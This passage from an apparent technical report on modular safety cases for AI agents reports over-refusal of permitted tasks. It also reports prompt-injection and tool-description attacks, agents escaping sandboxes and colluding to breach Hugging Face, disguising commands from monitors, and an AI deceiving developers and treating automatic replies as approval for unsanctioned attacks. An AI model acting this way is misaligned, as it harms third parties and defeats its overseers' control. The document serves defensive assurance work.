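The rows use different tests and measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In Progent's main test, Shi and colleagues approved every wider policy automatically, which switched off the protection their proof describes. The 1.0% therefore mostly measures how well a language model wrote the policies. Agent-C's 100% was almost guaranteed, because the test counted violations of the same rules that Agent-C enforced. The results on 17 hostile tasks in the shop are more informative, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful actions separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29% of them without restrictions and in none with Agent-C.

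With its policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a simple agent because hiding and revealing data adds steps. The table does not show this difference. The policy checks are essential, since without them FIDES let attacks through just as the simpler designs did.

ContrAgent did less well against hidden instructions. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o and found that ContrAgent, without a component to detect injected text, reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% and completed one task fewer than the unprotected agent. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. In some of these, the attacker only wanted the agent to put something in its reply, which is a failure of the fourth premise. In the other missed attacks, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves. Two of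 the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent was developed from, so independent tests would be valuable.

### What becomes provable

A permission argument covers every output of every model, including outputs that no tester thought of, so the $4,000 bound would still hold if the retailer fine-tuned its model again or switched to another provider. Behavioural tests support an estimate of the failure rate only for the model tested, on inputs like those in the test.

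SOPBench allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. When Xiao and colleagues put the procedures in the model's instructions and trusted it to follow them, the agent handled 94% of forbidden requests correctly but completed only 64% of permitted tasks, because it refused too often. With a weaker model, it handled only 45% of forbidden requests correctly. ContrAgent handled 98% of them correctly with both models, but the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker one. An agent still needs a good model to be useful, even if its safety against a listed violation no longer depends on the model.

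The proof does not cover what happens inside $S$. The retailer's agent could issue twenty $49 refunds to people who are owed nothing without breaking any of the system's limits. The retailer therefore needs evidence about the agent's behaviour to estimate how often it will pay wrongly, while the permissions limit how much each incident can cost. Permissions and the model's own behaviour can also reinforce each other. When Shi and colleagues ran an agent on Claude Sonnet 4, which resists hidden instructions relatively well, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

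### False descriptions of tools

The third premise is that the checker has a true description of what each tool does. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, attacked this premise. They studied a gate that hides a dangerous tool from the model unless the task needs it and the necessary authorisation is in place. Even a thoroughly manipulated model cannot call a tool it cannot see. But the gate relies on each tool's description to determine what the tool requires, what it does and how risky it is.

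An attacker who can change a tool's description can make the gate select a dangerous tool without persuading the model of anything. Iyer and Babu falsely described a dangerous tool as low-risk, ready to run immediately, and able to achieve the user's goal in one step. The gate then selected it as the shortest route to the goal. This worked for all eight dangerous tools they tried, in a simulated collection of 100 tools. Falsifying only the risk label worked in at most a quarter of cases, because the gate considers a tool's risk only if the tool lies on the route to the goal. Firms with limited time for checking descriptions should therefore start with the parts that state what a tool needs and what it does.

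Their defence, ContractGuard, has three parts:

- It rejects descriptions that lack a trusted signature.
- It compares each description with a trusted reference copy and restores any altered fields.
- After a tool runs, it compares the actual effects with the described ones and keeps undescribed effects out of the record that the gate uses for later decisions.

Iyer and Babu searched all 256 combinations of changes in their attack model for each tool. Some attacks succeeded against the first part alone, and some against the first two together, but none against all three. An earlier version of the second part checked only which authorisations a tool claimed to grant. The search showed that an attacker could keep the trusted signature and delete the tool's own authorisation requirement, so they extended the comparison to every field that the gate uses. Results from tests with six current models,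 including Claude Opus 4.8, matched the simulation.

ContractGuard again changes what must be trusted, this time from the descriptions to the reference copies. If an attacker replaces a reference copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's version. Its third part examines a tool's effects only after the tool has run, which is too late to recall a payment. Iyer and Babu recommend a trial run, a restricted environment or human confirmation before irreversible actions.

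A signature shows who approved a description, but it doesn't make the description true. Suppose the payment company's documentation gives amounts in cents, so the retailer's checker allows values up to 5,000, or $50. The company then changes the tool to accept dollars but forgets to update the documentation. Each refund can now reach $5,000, and the bound rises from $4,000 to $400,000, even though the checker works and every signature is valid. The retailer could protect itself by paying refunds from a separate account that holds only $4,000 and cannot be overdrawn, since that limit holds whether the tool takes amounts in cents or dollars.

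### Tools too general to analyse

The refund tool takes an order, an amount and a destination, so a reviewer can list what each combination does. A shell, which runs commands on a computer, accepts any text, so its effects can't be listed the same way. A checker may see that the agent is trying to run a script called "monthly report", but the effect depends on the script's contents, which the agent may have just written. No general method can determine in advance what an arbitrary program will do.

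Browsers cause a similar problem, because a click at the same point on the screen may open a help page or confirm a payment. Progent cannot yet handle agents that click on images of a screen. Shi and colleagues suggest restricting clicks to one region, but a safe region on one page may contain a "buy" button on the next. For tools like these, $S$ includes almost everything that the computer and its logged-in accounts can do. Even permission to use a single general function, such as email, can be too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a hidden instruction can still make the system send out private data in a message that looks plausible.

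A developer can instead limit what a model's commands can reach, without limiting the commands themselves. If the shell runs on a machine with no network connection, passwords or customer records, the safety argument has to describe only what that machine can reach. But the argument then depends on the restrictions holding, and the model may be able to break the mechanism that enforces them.

Permission arguments are strongest for repetitive work that needs only a few well-defined actions. A retailer's refund agent, for example, does not need a shell, so the retailer loses little by keeping its tools narrow. These arguments are weakest for the open-ended work that makes the most capable agents attractive, such as programming, where an agent would lose much of its value without a shell.

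### Human approval as a permission

Many designs send actions outside the automatic limits to a person. The retailer's agent could pay refunds up to $50 by itself and ask staff about larger ones. In the terms of the argument, the permitted set becomes

$$S = S_{\text{auto}} \cup S_{\text{approved}},$$

where $S_{\text{approved}}$ contains the actions that a person has agreed to. The checker can still enforce the need for approval exactly, but the claim that nothing in $S$ causes harm now depends on how well people judge the requests.

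The evidence that human review of permissions works is encouraging but thin. When a human reviewed Progent's first policy and every proposed expansion, no attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make after the first policy. But this was careful review in an experiment, so it doesn't show how often busy staff would approve something they should refuse. On another set of tests, Shi and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They thought people would also struggle to spot such attacks without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

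Costa and colleagues warn that requests for confirmation can lead to fatigue and expose people to manipulation. Even a low error rate matters when an attacker can keep asking. If a member of staff wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent refunds and a fraudster submits 50 independent requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The retailer should therefore limit the number and total value of approved refunds as well as automatic ones. It should also control what the reviewer sees, because if the agent writes the explanation on the approval form, a manipulated model can influence the reviewer. The form should take the order, delivery record and destination account directly from the retailer's database, and label any text the agent wrote.

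## When containment depends on the model's capabilities

A payment limit or a sealed machine restrains a model whatever its aims, but only if the model cannot alter the particular software that enforces the restriction. A safety argument that relies on such controls therefore depends on the model's capabilities, even if it does not depend on the model's aims.

Suppose a developer runs a model's commands in a sandbox, a computer cut off from other systems. Let $F$ be the set of flaws, known or unknown, that would let a program out, and $D(m)$ the set of flaws that model $m$ can find and use. The sandbox is sure to hold only if

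$$F \cap D(m) = \varnothing.$$

Engineers can shrink $F$ by fixing flaws and removing software, but they never have a complete list of the flaws. $D(m)$ tends to grow with each new model, so an unchanged sandbox can stop being secure when someone runs a stronger model in it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, to measure how well several models could hack. It had turned off the filters that protect its products because it wanted to see the most the models could do. Containment therefore depended on what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, but OpenAI assumed that they could not reach the internet through it or contact one another.

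Both assumptions were false. The agents left messages for one another in the package service, found previously unknown flaws in it, and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scoring software worked, because many of them had exercises with no solution.

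OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. OpenAI's technical report adds that the controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". The sandbox could thus hold models only up to some limit, but its builders had apparently not stated that limit as a level of capability.

They would also have needed to state it for groups of agents. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more compute for reasoning. A test of one agent with a modest budget would have been weak evidence of what hundreds of persistent agents could do.

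An OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. In late June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again by a new route. The repairs had removed some flaws from $F$ but had not changed the agents' demonstrated ability to find new ones.

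OpenAI has since removed the package service from these sandboxes and put two separate layers of network isolation around risky work. The service had undermined both the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. METR's investigation did not cover these fixes, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

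### Assumptions that were never true

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The tests relied on an outside company's test environment being offline, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Somebody needed to check the connection before the tests began, because a sandbox with fewer flaws would still have been online.

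In a contract, this counts as a false assumption rather than a failed guarantee, so the fault lies with whoever was supposed to ensure the assumption was true. The isolation between OpenAI's agents also rested on a false assumption. The agents shared one package service, which METR understands was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

The escape to the internet in July is harder to classify because there was no written limit on which models the sandbox could contain. If its builders had promised to contain any model, their guarantee failed. If they had promised to contain only models that could not find new flaws in the package service, the people who ran a stronger model in it broke that assumption. Without a written limit, it is also unclear whose job it was to notice that the models had become capable enough to escape.

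In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training, despite the tighter restrictions. Business Today reports that it exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its network settings kept the run offline. A less capable or less persistent model might have trained for weeks without finding the gap, and the lack of an escape would have looked like evidence that the settings worked. The absence of earlier escapes is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a new model, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

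The new monitoring flagged this escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluators gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but authorised them to attack only certain simulated networks. The instructions did not explicitly say what the agents could and could not do on the internet. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated networks. No software was meant to block these actions, so the tests relied on the model to infer the evaluators' unstated rule and obey it.

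### Relying on restraint

A well-behaved model may not need less containment. After the July attack, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and agents that share discoveries may need only one success.

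The next model, GPT-6 Astra, looked better still in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI planted decoys around the hardest ExploitGym exercises, and Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra behaved worse than Sol. It tested Astra before release, with its cyberattack filters switched off, in a simulation that included the internet. Without being asked, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people download and trust, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reports.

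During these attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation, though the institute thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside one. The two tests used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but a reader of the first alone would have expected less trouble from Astra than from Sol. Sandbox designers should therefore plan for a model that tries to get out, and ask how capable it would have to be to succeed.

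### A ceiling in the contract

The answer belongs in the containment module's assumption. If $\mathrm{cap}(m)$ is the model's ability to break out and $c$ is the most that the sandbox can withstand, the contract is

$$A:\ \mathrm{cap}(m) \le c, \qquad G:\ \text{no action gets past the boundary}.$$

To discharge $A$, the module about the model must guarantee an upper bound on $\mathrm{cap}(m)$ that is no higher than $c$. A model that exceeds $c$ voids the guarantee, even if it never tries to escape. With invented figures, the contract might read:

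> Sandbox 4.2 keeps agents off the internet for 72 hours if the model escaped from none of the 100 practice sandboxes in collection Y, in tests where 50 copies shared notes and each used 500 million tokens. A run may use at most 10 copies and 100 million tokens per copy. The guarantee covers the services on list Z and lapses if anyone changes the model, its tools or the list.

The difference between the tested and permitted numbers is a safety margin. The contract needs to limit tokens because a model can show more ability when it uses more compute. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

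A hundred trials without an escape are still consistent with a true escape rate of almost 3%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent copies would escape about 26% of the time. The practice sandboxes therefore have to be clearly easier to escape than the real one, Sandbox 4.2. A model that fails to escape any of them should then have a much smaller chance of escaping the real one, but someone still has to show that the practice sandboxes are easier in the ways that matter to a model.

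One model's failures are also weak evidence that its successor will fail. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

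Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that during the test the models' safeguards were off, the network was small, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. A misconfiguration also started the models further inside the network than the institute had intended, so even this test rested partly on a false assumption. The results do not show that Astra could break into any well-defended company, but they do show that a ceiling based on Sol's complete failure would have been useless one model later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat analyses of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

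Some tests are still hard enough to show an upper limit on a model's abilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Sol nor Astra solved any challenge at Elite, the top level. To rely on this result for containment, a developer would first have to show that its sandbox is at least as hard to break as an Elite challenge. Developers often build sandboxes from widely used software, and Astra found new flaws in such software during the same evaluation.

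The retailer's refund agent has no shell and can send its tools only a few kinds of input, so it can reach far fewer flaws than the agents in July could, which raises its ceiling. But the retailer cannot measure the model's hacking ability and would have to get an upper bound on it from the provider. If the provider switches to a stronger model, the retailer's checker may no longer be secure against it, even if the refund rules stay the same.

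### Measuring a model that may not stay contained

The developer needs the upper bound before it runs the model, but can only get it by running the model. The July attack happened during this kind of measurement. A cautious developer would assume that an untested model exceeds the old ceiling and strengthen the sandbox before testing. OpenAI did something similar in August when it found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security requirements and said it would recommend controls to outside testers.

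An agent can also become more capable during a run without any change to its weights. The July agents obtained passwords and learned from one another's discoveries. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an initial assessment. He wants developers to reassess what a model can do and whether its task should continue each time it acquires new capabilities. The ceiling in the contract should therefore apply to the agent together with whatever it has obtained so far.

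### Whether monitoring can cover the gap

If a sandbox may fail, the developer can try to detect an escape before it does harm. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack with its new monitoring, which would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of a serious alert that it is a false alarm. If staff had followed that rule, the agents would have had about an hour outside the sandbox before the pause.

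OpenAI ran the replay itself on a case it already knew, and it had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. In November, the AI Security Institute warned that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading. The replay also cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert, and in June they had let a test continue after one. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event, but catching one escape doesn't show how many the monitors miss.

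Monitoring also depends on the model's capabilities, because it works only if the model cannot falsify the records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one containing the disguised commands. In that case, the contract should identify the monitors' record and include the assumption that the model cannot reach it.

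The time available to respond also shrinks as models improve. On Zero Energy, the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took just over five hours. Responding within an hour would still have been quick enough, but a team that needed a day would have been in time for a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra and not for one by GPT-6.2 Astra. A promise to respond in time therefore also needs a capability ceiling.

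## What the deploying organization must guarantee

The retailer can stop its refund agent within four hours of an alarm only if someone with the authority to act is available to read the alert at any hour. When a firm rents its model, that person usually works for the integrator. The provider relies on the integrator for this and several other things but can see very little of the integrator's operations, so the integrator has to guarantee each of them and back each guarantee with evidence.

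### What the other modules assume

For the retailer's refund agent, the main items are:

| Item | What the other modules assume | How the retailer could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Attackers resemble those in the provider's tests, and a ban reaches the person responsible | Sign-up rules, and a trial in which staff try to return after a ban |
| Use | The agent handles orders and refunds, with the listed tools and instructions | An automatic comparison of the live settings with the list, and a sample of real chats |
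| Safeguards | Every message and tool result passes through the provider's filters | Harmless test phrases that the filters should block, sent by every route |
| Logs | The record is complete and the agent cannot edit it | Planted events that staff then look for in the record |
| Response | Someone stops the agent within four hours of an alarm | Unannounced drills, including at night |

A written policy would not be enough for any of these. Even drills give fairly weak evidence. If staff stop the agent in time in all of 20 drills, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. Setting a fixed daily budget for refunds may be more worthwhile than running that many drills.

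The intended use is probably the item that goes out of date most easily. Suppose the marketing department adds product advice to the agent, and a shopper asks which cleaning products are safe to mix. The model, the filters and the refund tool have not changed, but the retailer's refund tests now cover only part of what the agent does. Comparing settings would reveal the new instructions, but shoppers can also start asking different questions when no setting has changed, so someone also has to read the chats.

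Providers already ask integrators for much of this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises integrators to attack their own product before release, have people review outputs where possible, and give users a way to report problems to a human. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises integrators to compare each tool call with an approved scope, keep audit logs, and block the action if the reviewer is unavailable ("fail closed"). OpenAI treats these measures as separate from its own safeguards. Because most of them are recommendations, a provider cannot count them as guarantees until the integrator has committed to them.

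### Thousands of shoppers behind one account

In the earlier red-team example, replacing 12 banned accounts at two days each added 24 days to a tester's effort. If the tester also spent ten days finding jailbreaks, the provider would report 34 days in total.

The retailer's shoppers don't have accounts with the provider. The retailer has one, and its 50,000 monthly visitors all use the model through it. If the provider notices that one of them wants help with a weapon, it can respond in several ways:

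- It can block the message. The visitor then rewords it and tries again immediately.
- It can block the retailer, which stops the attacker along with everyone else. OpenAI first returns an error and sends a warning email, and it cuts off the organization if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. A vandal could exploit this rule to get the refund agent shut down.
- It can block the visitor, but only if the retailer labels each request with a code for the person who sent it.

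OpenAI calls such a code a safety identifier. It is usually a scrambled version of a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. An integrator that leaves them out may temporarily lose access to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models because of one suspicious user. If the integrator includes them, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after warnings and a human review.

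For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID instead. This does little to restore the ban, since a visitor can normally get a new session by opening a private browser window. If that takes a minute, the effort changes from

$$10\text{ days} + 12 \times 2\text{ days} = 34\text{ days}$$

to

$$10\text{ days} + 12 \times 1\text{ minute} \approx 10\text{ days}.$$

About 70% of the effort the provider measured has disappeared, although the model and filters are unchanged. OpenAI warns integrators that its blocks work only if integrators keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

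Short sessions also make attacks harder to notice. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this as an example of an attack that is visible only across many requests. If an attacker spreads 300 variations over 100 sessions, the provider sees what looks like 100 visitors who each sent three odd messages.

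OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces, so a shopper who uses both a retailer's text chat and its voice line will appear as two users unless the retailer sends the same identifier to both interfaces. Some integrators reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers, and the gateway must then pass the identifier along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that can do this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The retailer also needs a plan for shoppers whom OpenAI blocks by mistake, because OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

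The retailer can fix most of this fairly cheaply. Since a refund requires an order, the retailer could make shoppers log in before they can type freely, and send a code tied to the customer's account. Anonymous visitors could choose questions from a menu and receive prewritten help articles. The contract should then state how long a banned user takes to return, as measured by staff who have tried it. If it takes three hours, the total effort is 11.5 days, and the provider can recalculate the risk from that figure.

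The provider's bans would still not protect the retailer against fraud. OpenAI describes blocking identifiers only for activities involving biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the retailer has to find and ban refund fraudsters itself.

### The same model by another route

The safeguards around a model also depend on how a customer accesses it. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can opt out under an arrangement called zero data retention, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. A retailer that opts out for privacy therefore takes over part of OpenAI's monitoring, and its own module must include that monitoring.

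Providers find it harder to spot patterns across interactions when they don't store messages. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention are applied to each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that automatically compares related interactions, using content that stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, but the customer can see the full alert.

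Anthropic requires at least 30 days of record retention for its most capable models on every platform, according to *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can temporarily use some of these models without retention in internal applications, which would not obviously include a public refund agent. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a longer-term alternative that Anthropic has developed. The records stay in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's software searches them for misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring review by an Anthropic employee.

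This is attractive to a bank whose rules restrict who may read its records, but it also means the provider's safety case cannot rely on the provider's own staff to investigate an alert. Anthropic's announcement gives no deadline for the customer's staff, so if the provider's argument depends on someone acting by a certain time, the customer has to promise that separately.

Deploying a model through a cloud platform involves another firm. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies, and InfoQ (2026) reports that before Claude Fable 5, those companies never saw the data that customers sent to their models through Bedrock. A safety argument that relied on Anthropic's staff reading suspicious conversations would not have applied to Bedrock customers, even though they used the same model. AWS now requires customers to agree to share data with the model's provider before using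 certain models.

AWS and Anthropic seem to give conflicting descriptions of the arrangement for Fable 5. InfoQ quotes AWS as telling customers that their data will leave AWS's security boundary, whereas Anthropic tells Bedrock customers that retained data stays in AWS. An integrator should get a written answer about which is correct, because a firm cannot promise to respond to what is in records it cannot read.

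### What EU law makes firms tell each other

The EU's AI Act requires these firms to share some information. It calls whoever puts a model or a system on the market a "provider", so the retailer is also a provider because it supplies its own agent. The model's maker normally keeps the duties for the model, and the integrator takes on the duties for the system. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes an exception for makers that have explicitly excluded the EU market.

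Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, while protecting trade secrets. The minimum set by Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Information about training data could help the retailer judge whether two models are likely to share a weakness. But Annex XII does not require test results, so the retailer might not learn how often the model makes unauthorised payments, how hard the testers tried, or when their findings expire.

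Article 25 deals with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Suppose a recruitment firm bought the retailer's chat agent and adapted it to reject applicants. The recruiter would take over the provider's duties, and the retailer would have to supply the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. This agreement would be a natural place to record assumptions and guarantees. However, the Act leaves the details to the firms, and a refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer could not insist on such an agreement.

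The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover firms that modify someone else's model. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a firm becomes a provider of the model only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes this fraction as only a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

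The retailer would come nowhere near the threshold. If it does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, it should use a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. With 20,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each and a model of 100 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes

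$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{7}) = 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about 280,000 times less than the threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only ten examples. Compute is a reasonable sign that someone has built a substantially new model, but a poor sign of whether the old safety claims still hold. A firm could fine-tune away a model's refusals without having to produce new evidence about the model under this rule of thumb.

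Even a firm that crosses the threshold may not have to document the whole model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties on documentation, training data and copyright cover only the modification, although a firm that modifies a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties. But a safety argument needs evidence of how the modified model behaves, which separate descriptions of the original model and the added data would not provide.

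OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets these laws. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. One example is a material increase in risk from the model's use or from integrations "into OpenAI's systems". The example doesn't mention integrations into other firms' systems. OpenAI might still learn about a dangerous one through its monitoring, but in the framework it does not ask integrators to report what they build.

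OpenAI also commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. An integrator could use this list almost unchanged as the assumptions in a contract. But OpenAI does not promise in the framework to share the list with integrators, and the framework concerns severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage.

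### Failures that build up between firms

Each firm can do its own job correctly and the system can still go wrong. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with a company's mental health chatbot:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. An outside service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
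4. The company's server adds a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply based on it.
5. The company files a formal report about an employee who may only have had a bad day.

This can happen without any component being broken. The classification service might work well on single messages, but its makers might never have tested it with a month of work complaints attached. Its contract should then state the assumption that it receives one message at a time, so the company can see that its database violates this. Because each firm sees only its own components, Neumann and Singh suggest tracking data as it passes from one component to the next, which would at least let the company find the step at which the bad day came to be treated as a crisis. They do not measure how common such failures are.

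The problem is harder for engineers who put closed models into safety-critical products. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, give the examples of clinical assistants and systems that explain an automated car's decisions in real time. They warn that the development of general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, because those methods were meant for a specific context. They build on the BIG argument from York to set out what integrators should consider about the model and its use.

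*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on language models in cars, defines an upstream model partly as one whose data and training the integrator does not control. A car maker that integrates such a model can still decide what to connect it to. If the model explains the car's decisions to passengers and has no connection to the brakes, a wrong explanation may confuse someone but cannot make the car stop on a motorway. The car maker can verify that separation without seeing any of the provider's tests.

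### Evidence held by another firm

Some assumptions depend on the provider's tests, which the retailer usually cannot inspect. The provider cannot see how the retailer uses the model, especially if the provider keeps no messages. System cards, confidential reviews and outside auditors could each give the firms some of the evidence they lack.

System cards, the reports that providers publish with new models, are free and often contain many results. They are most useful for dangerous capabilities, about which every integrator needs much the same information. But the provider chooses which tests to report and writes one card for all its customers. The retailer will find little about refunds in the card and cannot check whether the testers overlooked something.

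In a confidential review, the retailer's own experts would read the provider's test records under a nondisclosure agreement. They could look at the failed cases and ask for tests that resemble the retailer's agent. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose here because publishing safety instructions can help attackers write jailbreaks tailored to them, as Neumann and Singh point out. A provider is unlikely to open its records to thousands of small customers, and most of those customers couldn't afford the experts.

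Customers can get more by acting together. Anthropic designed its new monitoring arrangement with more than 100 customers, including an association of security chiefs from the largest US banks. They gained control over their own data, but not access to Anthropic's safety tests. Still, a trade association of retailers could plausibly send one reviewer on behalf of all its members.

An outside auditor could examine both firms and tell each one whether the other meets its assumptions, without revealing the details. This already happens in information security. OpenAI's framework mentions SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent auditor checks whether a firm's controls worked over a period of time. Such audit reports commonly list the controls that customers must operate themselves for the provider's controls to work, which is very close to the assumption half of a contract.

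OpenAI's framework is less firm on model safety. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, who might evaluate a model or stress-test its safeguards. An auditor would also face a conflict of interest if the provider paid for the audit and could hire someone else next time. An audit of the provider alone would miss the shared account, because each firm's records could look in order. The auditor would have to trace a banned shopper from one firm's records to the other's.

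A small retailer will probably have to rely on the system card for evidence about dangerous capabilities, ask for an auditor's report on the safeguards, and test refunds itself. In return, it could give the provider a monthly summary of the number of banned shoppers, how long staff took to regain access after a test ban, and the results of its drills. The provider could then check its assumptions about bans and response times without reading customers' chats.

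## Re-arguing the case after an update

Most systems change soon after someone writes a safety case for them. The provider releases a new model or retrains a filter, or the retailer connects another tool to its agent. A modular safety case should limit the new argument to the part that changed.

### When a new part can replace an old one

This works only if the new part meets the old contract. Suppose the old part guaranteed $G$ under the assumption $A$, and the new part guarantees $G'$ under the assumption $A'$. The replacement is safe for every system that used the old part if

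$$A \Rightarrow A' \quad\text{and}\quad G' \Rightarrow G.$$

A replacement part must guarantee at least as much as the old one and assume no more about the other parts. For example, a provider might replace a filter that reads single messages with a better one that reads whole conversations. If a retailer's scaffold sends only the latest message, the new filter's assumption that it receives the whole conversation is false, so its guarantee doesn't hold.

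A particular system may need less than this. If a new version of the wheel loader's software stopped the arm within 0.06 radians instead of 0.04, it would break the old contract. The small loader's builder would have to reject it, but the giant loader's builder could accept it because nobody's safety there depended on precision. Integrators should therefore keep a list of the guarantees their systems depend on.

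They may also rely on something nobody wrote down. Suppose the retailer's alarm counts refusals by searching for the old model's usual phrase, "I can't help with that." A successor that refuses just as reliably in different words would silence the alarm without breaking any contract.

### Better overall, worse where it matters

Models are awkward parts to replace because training that improves one behaviour can change many others. Suppose the other modules rely on 30 properties of the model, and each has an independent 95% chance of surviving an update. The chance that all of them survive is

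$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

So even if nearly every property improves, the successor will probably break the old contract somewhere.

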